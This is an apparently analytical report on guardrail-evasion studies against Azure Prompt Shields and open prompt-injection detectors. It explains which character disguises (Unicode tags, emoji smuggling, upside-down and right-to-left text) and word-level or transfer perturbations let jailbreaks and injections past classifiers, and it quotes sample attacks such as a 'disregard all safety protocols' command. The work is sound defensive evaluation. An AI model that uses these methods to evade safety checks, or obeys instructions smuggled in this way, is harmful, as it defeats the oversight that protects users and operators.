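| Guardrails | Prompt Shields and Azure's harmful-content filter | Prompt Shields and five open models |
| Attacks used on Prompt Shields | Jailbreaks (number not given) | 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections |
| Character techniques | 5 | 12 |
| Word-level methods | 7 | 8 |
| Language model behind the guardrail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
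| Published measure | Reduction in detection | Share of altered texts labelled harmless |

The two measures in the last row can't be compared without conversion. Mindgard reported in 2024 that some techniques reduced detection of jailbreaks by as much as 100%. Prompt Shields started at a detection rate of 89.03%, which couldn't fall by 100 percentage points, so the reduction must be relative to the starting rate. If the 78.24% reduction is also relative, it would leave a detection rate of about 19%, which Hackett and colleagues would report as an evasion rate of about 81%.

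For the 2025 study, the researchers downloaded five of the six guardrails: two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, and a detector from Vijil. They could see these models' scores, so they knew when a change of wording brought a text closer to the threshold. Prompt Shields was the only black box. It was also the only commercial service, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, so the results can't show whether other commercial services would have done better.

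The 78 jailbreaks came from a public collection on GitHub. The published examples are paragraphs that ask the model to play a character with no rules. The prompt injections came from a public dataset called safe-guard-prompt-injection, which contains 10,296 texts, some of them attacks and the rest harmless. Its test portion has 2,060 texts, including 650 attacks. The researchers removed the attacks they considered jailbreaks, which left 476. They don't explain how they decided which attacks were jailbreaks.

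The testers then altered the attacks in two ways. One was to use character techniques, which change how the text is written, for example by replacing letters with look-alikes, adding invisible characters or turning the text upside down. A program applied each technique to each prompt and sent the altered copy to the guardrail.

Each word-level method estimates which words most influence the classifier's decision, replaces or misspells some of them, checks the new label, and tries again if the prompt is still detected. Word-level results therefore reflect many attempts on each prompt, whereas character-level results reflect a single altered copy.

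Hackett and colleagues assumed that an attacker could send unlimited queries. This assumption favors the attacker but is not far-fetched, because someone who wanted to hide an instruction in an email could open an Azure account, pay for the queries and test drafts before sending one. The victim's guardrail might have different settings, however.

The researchers don't give dates for their tests of Prompt Shields. They used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so at least part of the work must have come after Mindgard's report to Microsoft. The paper was published in April 2025, but it is unclear whether they tested the classifier before or after Microsoft deployed the stronger mitigations that Mindgard mentioned in October 2024.

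### How many attacks the guardrails caught at the start

Before altering anything, the researchers ran the original attacks through each guardrail. The counts in this table follow from their percentages.

| Guardrail | Jailbreaks detected, of 78 | Attacks detected in the injection dataset, of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 89.74% (70) | 58.92% (383) |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 98.71% (77) | 38.31% (249) |
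| Protect AI, version 2 | Not tested | 84.15% (547) |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 100% (78) | 99.85% (649) |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 100% (78) | 99.08% (644) |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | 87.17% (68) | Not tested |

Prompt Shields missed 8 of the 78 jailbreaks, a detection rate of 89.74%. With so few prompts, the detection rate for jailbreaks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%. Mindgard reported a similar rate of 89.03% in 2024, but that figure must come from a different set of prompts or a different way of counting, because no whole number of detections out of 78 gives 89.03%.

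Prompt Shields did much worse on the injection dataset, where it missed 267 of the 650 attacks (41%) before anyone tried to disguise them. Only the first version of Protect AI's detector caught fewer.

Meta's Prompt Guard missed one of the 650, but this doesn't show that it is the better product, because Hackett and colleagues left out the 1,410 harmless texts in the test portion and so didn't measure the false positive rate. A program that labelled every text an attack would have scored 100% in both columns.

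They also counted either of Prompt Guard's two attack labels, jailbreak or injection, as a detection. Jacob and colleagues, who reported 22.82% for the same tool, used a stricter rule.

Public test data may also make detectors look better than they are. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), HiddenLayer, a security company with its own detection model, warned that detection rates on public datasets become inflated as developers train their classifiers on known attacks. It also found that many datasets contain too many weak variants of well-known jailbreaks. HiddenLayer didn't review either of the collections used in the 2025 evasion study, and it isn't known whether Microsoft trained on them. But all 78 jailbreaks were public, so the 89.74% detection rate may be too high for new jailbreaks.

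### Why the starting rate can't be subtracted from the evasion rates

The evasion rates from Hackett and colleagues include attacks that a guardrail had already missed without a disguise. The obvious way to isolate the disguise's effect is to subtract the share missed before it was applied from the share missed after.

Nvidia's NeMo Guard, for example, missed 10 of the 78 original jailbreaks, or 12.82%. Its published evasion rate for three of the character techniques is also 12.82%, so those techniques probably had no effect. Someone who saw only the evasion rate would think the techniques had defeated the guardrail about one time in eight.

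For jailbreaks, the subtraction works because both rates are shares of the same 78 prompts. For prompt injections it doesn't. The starting rate of 58.92% is 383 of 650, and no whole number out of 476 would give that percentage: 280 gives 58.82% and 281 gives 59.03%. The evasion rates use the smaller set. For example, the 63.03% that the researchers report for one word-level method is 300 of 476. (The character results fit a total of 475, but one missing prompt makes no practical difference.)

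The starting rate therefore includes 174 texts that the researchers later removed as jailbreaks. They don't report how many of these texts Prompt Shields caught, and the number it missed among the remaining 476 originals depends on that figure.

| If Prompt Shields caught this share of the 174 removed texts | Originals missed among the 476 | Extra misses when the evasion rate is 63.03% |
|---|---|---|
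| All of them | 267 (56%) | 33 (7 percentage points) |
| 89.74%, as with the 78 jailbreaks | 249 (52%) | 51 (11 points) |
| 58.92%, as with the whole 650 | 196 (41%) | 104 (22 points) |
| None of them | 93 (20%) | 207 (43 points) |

The 22 points in the third row come from simple subtraction, which assumes that Prompt Shields detected the removed jailbreaks at the same rate as the other texts. The second row seems more likely, since the classifier did well on the separate set of jailbreaks. If so, the altered wording added only about half as many misses as the subtraction gives, and the classifier missed more than half of the injections even before they were altered.

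For some techniques, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Adding accents to letters produced 180 misses, an evasion rate of 37.89%. The accents made detection much worse if Prompt Shields had missed 93 of the originals, but better if it had missed 267.

The researchers could resolve this by publishing how many of the 476 originals the service detected. Someone else could send the released texts to the service, but Microsoft has kept updating the classifier, so the new count might differ.

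### Did anyone test document screening?

In its 2024 study, Mindgard tested Prompt Shields only with jailbreaks, and it had begun that work five weeks before Zarfati announced document screening. Mindgard nevertheless wrote in its June 2024 advisory, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion*, that its techniques let both prompt injections and jailbreaks through. The results it published that year support only the claim about jailbreaks.

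The 2025 study is harder to interpret because Hackett and colleagues don't state, even in the published version, whether they sent the injections in the API's `userPrompt` field, its `documents` field or both. They say Prompt Shields covers direct attacks, which they equate with jailbreaks, and indirect attacks, which they equate with prompt injections. Mindgard doesn't identify the field either in its description of the released data, which lists only the technique, the original text and the altered text.

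There is some indirect evidence that the researchers used the prompt field. They placed each guardrail in front of GPT-4o-mini and screened inputs before the model received them, which suggests they treated the inputs as ordinary user messages. If they used Azure's built-in filter instead of calling the API directly, a bare prompt would not have triggered document screening, because Microsoft requires developers to embed and format documents for that check.

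Whether a test submits text as a user prompt or a document matters because Microsoft looks for different attacks in each. It lists falsified content and attempts to obtain data as attack classes for documents but not for user prompts. The published examples of prompt injections include a request for a fake news article, a request to a health chatbot for sensitive information about a patient, and a demand for a company's financial data under the pretext of a security test.

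The request for a fake news article fits none of the four jailbreak classes, so if it went into the prompt field, Prompt Shields would be correct under Microsoft's definitions to label it harmless, but the study would still count a miss. In the document field, the same label would be an error. The 58.92% detection rate could therefore mean that the document shield fails to detect about four in ten plain commands, or that the user shield does not flag many requests it was never meant to flag.

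HiddenLayer describes a similar problem in other datasets, which often mix real injection attempts with requests for toxic or politically biased text that use no attack technique. The detection rate on such a mixture is a poor measure of security.

Even if the researchers did use the document field, they didn't recreate a typical document attack. Their published injections are one or two sentences long and stand alone, while Eve's email to Bob is long and mostly ordinary, with the hostile instructions near the end. The ordinary text might hide the instructions from a classifier by making them a small part of the input, or it might make them easier to detect, because an order to an assistant looks out of place in a letter between friends. The study included no long documents, so it can't show which effect is stronger. The contest in which participants wrote whole emails is therefore better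 evidence on document attacks.

### Whether the altered attacks still work

An attack that gets past Prompt Shields must still influence the language model. Hackett and colleagues state in their abstract that their methods evade detection while "maintaining adversarial utility", but in their discussion of limitations they acknowledge that the changes may have made the prompts less effective. They ran some checks but give no figures, and they call for more rigorous measurement. GPT-4o-mini was the model behind the guardrails throughout, but they don't report how often it followed an altered prompt.

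In one of the researchers' own examples, a word-level method took a command to disregard all safety protocols, which Prompt Shields had blocked, and replaced "disregard" with "regard". The classifier labelled the new version harmless, and the researchers list it as a successful bypass. But the command is now an instruction to respect the safety protocols. The request for classified information that follows it remains, so the text isn't innocent, but it no longer includes an attempt to override the rules.

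A single bad substitution shows that a text can count as a success in the study after losing much of its force. It doesn't show that the methods usually fail, and most of the other published examples keep their meaning better. The character techniques don't change the words, but the model may be unable to read them.

The researchers also don't report how many of the original prompts worked on GPT-4o-mini. Some may have failed, particularly the public jailbreaks, because model developers train against known attacks, as the makers of classifiers do. If an original and its altered copy both failed, the alteration didn't weaken the attack, but the attack was never a threat to that model.

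Mindgard goes further in its summary and says that a language model can still understand text that an attacker has disguised to get past its guardrail. This is certainly possible for some inputs. To show how common it is, the researchers would have to send every altered prompt to the model and count how often the guardrail passed the text and the model then did what the attacker wanted. Without that count, an evasion rate is only an upper bound on the success rate of the altered prompts in the test.

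## Evasion by altered characters: results and explanation

An attacker can disguise a text by keeping its words and changing the characters that spell them. Hackett and colleagues tried twelve ways of doing this on Prompt Shields. The classifier missed 8 of their 78 jailbreaks before the change and an average of 47 after it. It also missed 72% of the altered prompt injections, but it had probably missed about half of the unaltered ones.

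### Four families of techniques

Computers store each character as a number, and a standard called Unicode assigns the numbers. Unicode covers more than 100,000 characters, including letters from different alphabets that look alike, accents, and characters that don't appear on the screen. Two texts can therefore look identical to a person but consist of different numbers. The twelve techniques fall into four families.

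| Family | Techniques in the 2025 study | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike and accented letters | Digits in place of letters, letters from other alphabets, accents on vowels | Normal or slightly odd text |
| Spacing, invisible and missing characters | Spaces between letters, zero-width characters, random deletions | Stretched text, normal text or text full of typing errors |
| Reversed and restyled text | Right-to-left order, upside-down letters, full-width letters, underlining | Strange but mostly legible text |
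| Text in characters that don't display | Unicode tags, emoji smuggling | Nothing, or a single emoji |

Full-width letters are wide versions of Latin letters, designed to line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. Zero-width characters take up no space, so a word can contain several of them and look unchanged.

Unicode tags and emoji smuggling hide the message instead of distorting it. Microsoft (2026) explains in an article on a phishing campaign that Unicode has a largely abandoned set of "tag" characters that mirrors ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Most programs don't display these characters, so a message written in them looks blank to a person, but software that processes the raw text still receives every character. Emoji smuggling similarly hides a message in invisible characters that normally control how an emoji looks.

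The appearance of altered text hardly matters in a jailbreak, because only the attacker needs to see the prompt, but it matters more in a document attack. Someone who opens an attacker's email and finds an upside-down paragraph may get suspicious, but they can't see instructions written in tag characters. Text extraction exposes white text on a white background because it discards colour, but it may keep invisible characters such as tags.

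### The idea before language models

Spammers used such tricks before researchers studied them closely. In 2018, people working on the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters that had turned up in sextortion emails. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues recount this in *Bad Characters* (2021), where they developed the tricks into a general method for attacking language software.

They defined four classes of change that people can't see or are unlikely to notice. Two were invisible characters and look-alike letters. The other two used control characters, either to display text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it, or to delete letters from the screen but not from the stored text. (The deletion technique in the 2025 study is different, as it simply removes random letters.)

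The researchers used a search algorithm to choose where to put the changes, based only on the output of the system under attack. In one example, a filter rated an insulting sentence 96.8% toxic. The rating fell to 8.2% after the researchers inserted extra characters, each followed by a backspace that removed it from view. One change could make vulnerable systems perform much worse, and three could break most of them. The systems included commercial services from Microsoft and Google.

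Boucher and colleagues used text that a person could understand but software couldn't. Someone who attacks a guardrail needs text that the classifier misclassifies but the language model behind it can still interpret.

### Why a classifier can miss what a model understands

Such gaps exist because Prompt Shields and the model it protects are separate networks, each with its own training data and its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

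A tokenizer may treat a common word such as "funding" as a single token, but an invisible character inserted in the middle may split it into "fun", an unexpected symbol and "ding". The classifier then scores a sequence that rarely or never appeared in its training examples. Microsoft found this alteration in phishing emails that offered business loans. Its search for tag characters, which are invisible, matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The senders were trying to get past ordinary email filters and had hidden no instructions for an AI assistant. *Emoji Attack* (2024) describes the same weakness in open models that classify text as harmful or harmless. Splitting a word with a space could change their classification.

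The language model also receives the broken word but copes better, probably because of its training data. Large language models learn from huge collections of text in which people misspell, decorate and encode words. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection techniques, notes that detectors often handle only plain, mostly English text and that training against attacks includes few encoded or distorted examples. Detectors also tend to be small. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, whereas large language models have billions.

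The classifier may never receive hidden text. Mindgard reports that guardrail tokenizers removed the text inside a smuggled emoji before classification, so the classifier scored only the emoji. Training the classifier on more examples can't help if the tokenizer has already removed the text. Mindgard lists Prompt Shields among the guardrails that emoji smuggling fully evaded, but Microsoft hasn't published its tokenizer, so for Prompt Shields this explanation is an inference from the result.

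A classifier can miss an attack even when its internal activity reflects the harmful content. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which look for harmful requests. They trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain text and applied it without retraining to disguised versions. When they inserted zero-width characters, the probe detected the harmful content of 7 or 8 requests in every 100 that the guardrail nevertheless labelled safe.

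In those cases, the network contained information about the harm, so better training of the final decision might have been enough to catch them. This evidence is limited because a probe can show that information is present but not that the guardrail could have used it. In the same study, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters, while WildGuard blocked none.

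Language models also differ in which invisible text they decode well. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models follow invisible instructions, using 270 cases, two encodings and several levels of hint about how to decode them. OpenAI's models were better at decoding zero-width characters, and Anthropic's were better with Unicode tags. An attacker who hides text in tags may therefore get past the classifier but still fail if the application's model decodes tags poorly.

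### The 2024 results for Prompt Shields

Mindgard tested five techniques on jailbreaks in 2024: accents, look-alike letters, digits, spaces and zero-width characters. The first four cut detection by 78.24% to 100%, while zero-width characters raised it by 12.32%.

That rise confirms that the published figures are relative changes. Adding 12.32 percentage points to the starting rate of 89.03% would give 101.35%, which is impossible, but increasing 89.03% by 12.32% of itself gives almost exactly 100%.

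| Alteration | Published change | Detection rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.03% |
| Zero-width characters | +12.32% | 100% |
| Least effective of the other four techniques | −78.24% | About 19% |
| Most effective technique | −100% | 0% |

Prompt Shields detected every jailbreak altered with zero-width characters, the hardest of the five techniques for a person to notice. Mindgard doesn't explain why. If Microsoft had removed the characters before classification, the detection rate should have stayed at 89%, so the classifier may have treated them as a sign of an attack. This would fit Microsoft's definition of its encoding class, which includes character transformations.

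It would also be reasonable for a classifier to learn this. Microsoft found that tag characters were so rare in ordinary email that their presence was itself a strong warning sign. The main legitimate exceptions were the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

But a classifier that reacts to odd characters may also flag harmless text that contains them. Mindgard gives no results for harmless prompts with the same alterations, so the 100% could partly reflect this. Zhang and colleagues checked whether two guardrails block text merely because it is encoded and found little sign of this, though Prompt Shields may behave differently.

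### The 2025 results beside the starting miss rates

In the 2025 study, the evasion rate for Prompt Shields, averaged over the twelve techniques, was 60.15% for jailbreaks and 71.98% for prompt injections. The disguises may still have worked better on jailbreaks, because Prompt Shields already missed more of the injections before they were disguised.

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
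| Missed before alteration | 10.26% | Between 20% and 56%, probably about 52% |
| Missed after alteration, on average | 60.15% | 71.98% |
| Added by the alteration | 50 percentage points | Between 16 and 52 points, probably about 20 |

The effect is large and certain for jailbreaks, but it can only be estimated for injections because the published starting rate includes attacks that Hackett and colleagues later removed.

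The classifier had fewer injection detections to lose, so the smaller effect on injections doesn't necessarily mean that it resists disguise better in those attacks. On average, the alterations eliminated 56% of the jailbreak detections and, on the same estimate, about 41% of the injection detections.

Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether Microsoft's stronger mitigations of late 2024 worked. In 2024, for each of four of the five techniques, Prompt Shields detected at most about 19% of jailbreaks. In the 2025 study, it detected about 40% of the altered jailbreaks on average, but that average includes zero-width characters and seven techniques that weren't in the 2024 test, and the researchers don't say which version of the classifier they tested.

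### Which techniques worked best

Hackett and colleagues report the results for individual techniques mainly as averages across all the guardrails they tested, so the two middle columns of this table are not specific to Azure. The last column gives the fewest jailbreaks that Prompt Shields could have missed, given the average.

| Technique | Average evasion, prompt injections | Average evasion, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed by Prompt Shields, of 78 |
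|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji smuggling | 100% | 100% | 78 |
| Upside-down text | 63.54% | 100% | 78 |
| Right-to-left text | 78.69% | 99.23% | At least 75 |
| Digits in place of letters | 81.18% | 94.62% | At least 57 |
| Unicode tags | 90.15% | 81.79% | At least 7 |
| Random deletions | 26.82% | 7.95% | No minimum |

An average of 100% means that every guardrail, including Prompt Shields, missed every prompt. For right-to-left text, the five guardrails that the researchers tested on jailbreaks missed 387 of 390 attempts in total. Even if all three detections came from Prompt Shields, it still missed 75 of its 78 attempts.

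The 60.15% average combines very uneven results. By the same arithmetic, emoji smuggling, upside-down text, right-to-left text and digits account for more than half of Prompt Shields' misses. The other eight techniques had an average miss rate between 40% and 44%, still about four times the starting rate. An attacker who picked a technique at random would therefore do much worse than one who picked from the top of the table.

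Random deletions barely worked on any guardrail. Together, the five guardrails missed 19 of 390 unaltered jailbreaks and 31 after the deletions. Missing letters also break up tokens, so broken tokens are evidently not enough to evade a detector. A likely reason is that typing errors are common in ordinary writing, and therefore in the detectors' training data, whereas upside-down text is rare.

The techniques with the highest evasion rates aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Upside-down text hid every jailbreak from every guardrail, but some language models may also have trouble interpreting it. Similarly, a model can't follow instructions hidden in an emoji if it can't decode them.

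### How much training can help

Protect AI's two detectors are the best evidence in the study that this weakness can be reduced. On altered prompt injections, the average evasion rate fell from 77.32% for the first detector, released in November 2023, to 20.26% for the second, released in April 2024. The company built both from the same small language model, so they presumably share a tokenizer, and the improvement must come mostly from the training.

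Part of that improvement came from the second version being much better at recognising attacks in general, with or without altered characters. The first version missed 61.69% of the unaltered attacks in the injection dataset, and the second missed 15.85%.

The second version also seems to resist disguise better. Emoji smuggling still evaded it every time, and Unicode tags evaded it at least half the time. These two techniques account for most of its 20.26% average evasion rate. With the other ten, it missed between 4% and 9% of the injections on average. This is lower than its starting miss rate, probably because the starting set included jailbreaks that the researchers later removed, and Protect AI hadn't trained the second version to detect jailbreaks.

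The pattern fits the two explanations for evasion. The classifier can be trained to recognise altered characters that reach it, such as accents or spaces, but if the tokenizer discards the message, the text has to be prepared differently before classification.

Microsoft can do both because it controls the whole service. The results for Protect AI show that a small classifier can resist most of these techniques. They don't show that Microsoft has done both, or how many extra false alarms that resistance causes.

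### Tests of other detectors in 2026

The 2026 studies of disguised attacks tested other guardrails, so the 2025 figures appear to be the latest detailed ones for Prompt Shields. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested several detectors on 405 attacks disguised with digits, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. The second version of Protect AI's detector caught 90.6% of them, slightly more than the 85.8% it caught in the full set of test attacks. PromptGuard 2, the successor to Meta's Prompt Guard, caught only 32.4% of the disguised attacks, but the disguises were probably not the main reason, since it caught only 36.9% of the full set.

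Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own on examples that included the same kinds of alteration. These caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of the disguised attacks. Detectors can therefore learn to recognise known disguises, but the test did not show that they would recognise new ones. The detectors also flagged between 38% and 47% of a set of harmless prompts that the researchers had chosen to resemble attacks, a problem that the detection rates alone would not reveal.

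Fully encoded prompts seem harder to detect than prompts with altered letters. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on several kinds of attack and found that encoded prompts reduced their accuracy the most. The encodings included the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters. Microsoft lists ciphers among the attacks that Prompt Shields is meant to detect, but none of the five techniques of 2024 or the twelve of 2025 was a cipher.

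## Evasion by altered words, and help from open models

An attacker can also change a few well-chosen words and leave the rest of a text alone. Hackett and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this on Prompt Shields. The classifier missed 8 of their 78 jailbreaks before the changes and about 10 after them, a much smaller effect than altered characters had. It missed about 300 of their 476 prompt injections after the changes, up from probably about 250 before. When the researchers used an open detector to decide which words to change, the average number of missed injections rose to 333.

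### Ranking the words, then changing them

A word-level method can find the words that most affect the score by deleting one word at a time and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose an attack scores 0.93. If it scores 0.71 without "ignore" and 0.92 without "please", the method ranks "ignore" near the top and "please" near the bottom.

It then replaces or misspells words in that order until the classifier no longer flags the text. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change of wording, chosen by an algorithm, that reverses the classifier's decision but roughly keeps the meaning.

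Such changes can work because classifiers learn to associate certain words with attacks. Shire and Kim describe earlier research that traced false alarms to "lexical shortcut learning", in which a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. An attacker can exploit the same shortcut by removing those words from a real attack.

The researchers ran all eight methods with TextAttack, an open-source software library. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in its documentation, divides such methods into those that introduce typing errors and those that use synonyms. The first kind keeps the text looking almost the same, while the second keeps its meaning almost the same. The page also reports that one misspelling method, used against a program that sorts film reviews, changed about three words in a typical 19-word review and sent about 33 queries for each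 success.

### Why a label without a score is less useful

Prompt Shields returns only a label, so inputs scoring 0.71 and 0.92 would both come back as "attack", with no way to rank them. *LimeAttack* (2023), a paper on classifiers that return only a label, points out that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label.

A tester can recover some of this information. *LimeAttack* adapts a technique that researchers normally use to explain a model's decisions. In general terms, the technique removes many different combinations of words, records the label each time, and uses those labels to estimate how much each word affects the result. However, each combination requires another query.

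All eight methods evaded Prompt Shields on between 61% and 70% of the injections. Against Protect AI's second detector, whose scores the researchers could see, the rates ranged from 45% to 88%. The rates on Prompt Shields seem to be closer together because the methods had little to guide them on which words mattered, so each had less chance to do better than the others.

### The results as counts

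The average evasion rate for Prompt Shields was 12.98% on jailbreaks and 62.91% on prompt injections. The eight methods' rates on jailbreaks ranged from 11.54% to 15.38%, or 9 to 12 of the 78 prompts. Prompt Shields had missed 8 of the prompts in their original form. If the counts include those 8, the most effective methods got four more prompts past it, and the least effective got one more.

Hackett and colleagues don't state whether they do. The 9 to 12 could instead be prompts that Prompt Shields caught at first and then missed. In that case, it missed 17 to 20 in total, and its detection rate fell from 90% to between 74% and 78%.

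This second reading is plausible because Mindgard's 2024 study counted an evasion only when the label changed from jailbreak to harmless, and TextAttack's success rate excludes any text the classifier already gets wrong. In the film-review example, the classifier misjudged 43 of 200 reviews before any attack, and the attack then flipped 128 of the other 157. The documentation gives the success rate as 81.5% (128 of 157). Counting every review the classifier got wrong by the end would give 85.5% (171 of 200).

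However, results for the other guardrails support the first reading. Nvidia's NeMo Guard caught 68 of the 78 original jailbreaks, so at most 68 could have changed from caught to missed. Yet the study reports a 96.15% evasion rate for one method against it, or 75 of 78. Similarly, Protect AI's first detector caught only 249 of the 650 attacks in the injection dataset, but the average evasion rate against it on the 476 injections was 95.18%, or about 453. Both evasion rates must include texts that the guardrails had missed from the start. The researchers presumably counted the same way for Prompt Shields, so a gain of one to four jailbreaks is more likely.

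The effect was also modest in 2024. Mindgard reported that seven word-level methods reduced detection of jailbreaks by 5.13% to 12.82%. Whether those are relative changes or percentage points, Prompt Shields still caught between 76% and 84% of the altered prompts.

For injections, 62.91% is about 300 of the 476. Based on the best estimate of how many were missed before the words were altered, the changes added about 50 misses, but they could have added anywhere from about 33 to 207.

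The two averages don't show that injections are five times as easy to disguise as jailbreaks, because Prompt Shields probably missed far more of the injections to begin with. Before anyone changed a word, it missed 10% of the jailbreaks and probably about 52% of the injections, which accounts for most of the 50-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, warn that attack success rates are comparable only under certain conditions. A fairer measure here is the share of the original detections that the changes removed, which was about 3% for jailbreaks and, on the best estimate, 22% for injections.

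Word changes therefore seem to work better on injections than on jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues attribute this to length. Many of their injections are only a sentence or two, while their jailbreaks are longer and more complex, so changing one word in a jailbreak makes less difference.

### Borrowing a ranking from an open detector

Because the researchers couldn't see Prompt Shields' scores, they then used Protect AI's second detector, which anyone can download, to rank the words in each attack. They changed the words in that order, sent the altered texts to Prompt Shields, and still used its label to judge whether an attempt had worked. This is a transfer attack because it uses knowledge gained from one model against another.

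The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages. "Own" means the method used only Prompt Shields' labels, and "borrowed" means the ranking came from the Protect AI model.

| Method | What it changes | Jailbreaks missed, of 78: own | Borrowed | Injections missed, of 476: own | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words, using a model that fills in blanks | 9 | 10 | 300 | 338 |
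| BERT-Attack | Words, using a model that fills in blanks | 9 | 11 | 311 | 348 |
| Alzantot | Words, keeping the best of many variants | 10 | 10 | 295 | 343 |
| PWWS | Words, using synonyms | 12 | 15 | 292 | 341 |
| TextFooler | Words, using synonyms | 9 | 10 | 300 | 343 |
| TextBugger | Words and spelling | 9 | 12 | 333 (or 299) | 337 |
| DeepWordBug | Spelling | 12 | 14 | 303 | 321 |
| Pruthi | Spelling | 11 | 9 | 296 | 293 |

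For injections, seven of the eight methods improved, and BERT-Attack had the highest evasion rate, at 73.11%. For jailbreaks, six improved, and PWWS had the highest rate, at 19.23%.

Hackett and colleagues report the improvements as relative changes, which can make small differences look large. The biggest improvement on jailbreaks, TextBugger's 33.33%, is a rise from 9 prompts to 12. The biggest on injections is only 16.78%, but it is more important because it is a rise from 292 prompts to 341.

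One figure in the comparison is probably wrong. The paper gives TextBugger's original success rate on injections as 69.96%, or 333 prompts, and calls TextBugger the most effective method before the transfer. But the paper's full results list 62.82%, or 299 prompts, and only that figure fits the published average of 62.91%. The average of the eight borrowed-ranking results is also 69.96%, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. If so, the borrowed ranking let TextBugger succeed with 38 more injections, not 4, and the experiment worked somewhat better than reported.

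### Could the gains be chance?

The researchers report no significance tests and don't mention repeating the runs. Chance could easily explain the gains in jailbreaks. No method gained more than three from the borrowed ranking. TextBugger gained three, and the most favourable case for the ranking is that the two runs differed on only those three prompts. Even then, all three differences would go the same way by chance one time in four, as with three tosses of a fair coin.

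The pattern across methods is also weak evidence. Six methods improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. If each of the seven that changed were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because all the methods worked on the same 78 prompts.

The injection results are stronger. BAE, BERT-Attack, Alzantot, PWWS and TextFooler each gained 37 to 49 prompts. By a simple test that treats the two runs as separate samples, gains that large would arise by chance about one time in 100 or less. DeepWordBug's gain of 18 and Pruthi's loss of 3 could easily be chance. The ranking seems to have helped the methods that replace words but not those that only misspell them.

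Besides chance, an update to Prompt Shields could explain some of the difference. Microsoft keeps updating the classifier, and the researchers don't say how much time passed between the two sets of runs. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random ranking, or with one from a model trained for an unrelated task. Such a comparison would show whether the methods benefited from what the Protect AI model had learned about attacks or would have worked as well with any fixed order.

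The choice of open model may also have limited the gains on jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's second detector to rank the words in jailbreaks, even though they had left it out of their main jailbreak tests because the company hadn't trained it to detect jailbreaks. An open detector trained on jailbreaks might have ranked the words better, so the small gains don't prove that transfer fails for jailbreaks.

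### How far secrecy protects the classifier

Hiding the scores probably protects Prompt Shields somewhat. With word-level changes, it missed an average of about 2 more jailbreaks than without them. The increase was larger for all four guardrails whose scores the researchers could see: about 10 for Meta's Prompt Guard, 18 for Protect AI's first detector, 28 for Vijil and 41 for NeMo Guard.

This isn't a clean test of secrecy, because the guardrails differ in many other ways. A clean test would attack the same classifier twice, once with its scores visible and once without, and for Prompt Shields only Microsoft could do that. A detector can also resist these methods without hiding anything. Prompt Guard's average evasion rate on injections was 2.76%, or about 13 of the 476, even though the researchers had its scores. (It may also flag more harmless texts.)

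The transfer experiment shows that keeping Prompt Shields' scores secret offers limited protection, because attackers can use open detectors published by other companies instead. If two detectors learned from similar attacks, they may well react to the same words, and one detector's ranking of those words will be a fair guide to the other's. An attacker can also compute the ranking on their own computer, where Microsoft can't see or limit the queries.

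In a summary for Mindgard, Hackett and colleagues call the transfer "a powerful result" and write that an attacker can train against a similar model and reuse what they learn. This claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because they used one open model against one closed service, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how similar the two are. In the paper, they acknowledge that the reasons for the transfer remain unclear.

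On injections, the borrowed ranking raised the average number of misses from about 300 to 333, so it evidently provided some of the information that Prompt Shields' hidden scores would have. How much is unknown, since no one has published results using the real scores. A company that relies on the service should treat the hidden scores as a modest obstacle to attackers, and as no obstacle to those who alter characters, since those techniques need no ranking.

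### Does the altered text still ask for the same thing?

All these counts rest on the assumption that an altered attack is still an attack. The paper gives two examples of injections that Prompt Shields caught until the researchers altered them using the borrowed ranking, and the two examples support quite different conclusions.

One alteration changed "disregard" to "regard", which left a command to respect the safety protocols. The label "harmless" is at least defensible for that command, so the study may have counted a correct decision as a failure.

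In the other, "legislation" replaced "laws" in a request for a fake news story about the abolition of privacy laws. This is better evidence of a weakness, because the meaning is the same and the two labels can't both be right. It isn't certain which label was wrong, because the original detection may have been a false alarm if the researchers submitted the request as a user prompt.

Examples from the wider study fall between these two. One changed a request to a health chatbot for "sensitive" information about a patient into a request for "specific" information, which a doctor might reasonably ask for. Another only dropped a letter from the word "fake", which would hardly confuse a language model.

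Replacement methods are prone to this problem because they have no reliable way to check meaning. A model that fills in blanks proposes words that suit the sentence, and "regard" is as grammatical there as "disregard". Many methods use a second model to reject changes that alter the meaning too much, but that model also makes mistakes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined the output of two leading synonym methods and found that the changes often failed to preserve the meaning and that 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. Human raters wanted much closer matches than the methods required. Some of the researchers had helped build TextAttack, so they were not hostile to the technique.

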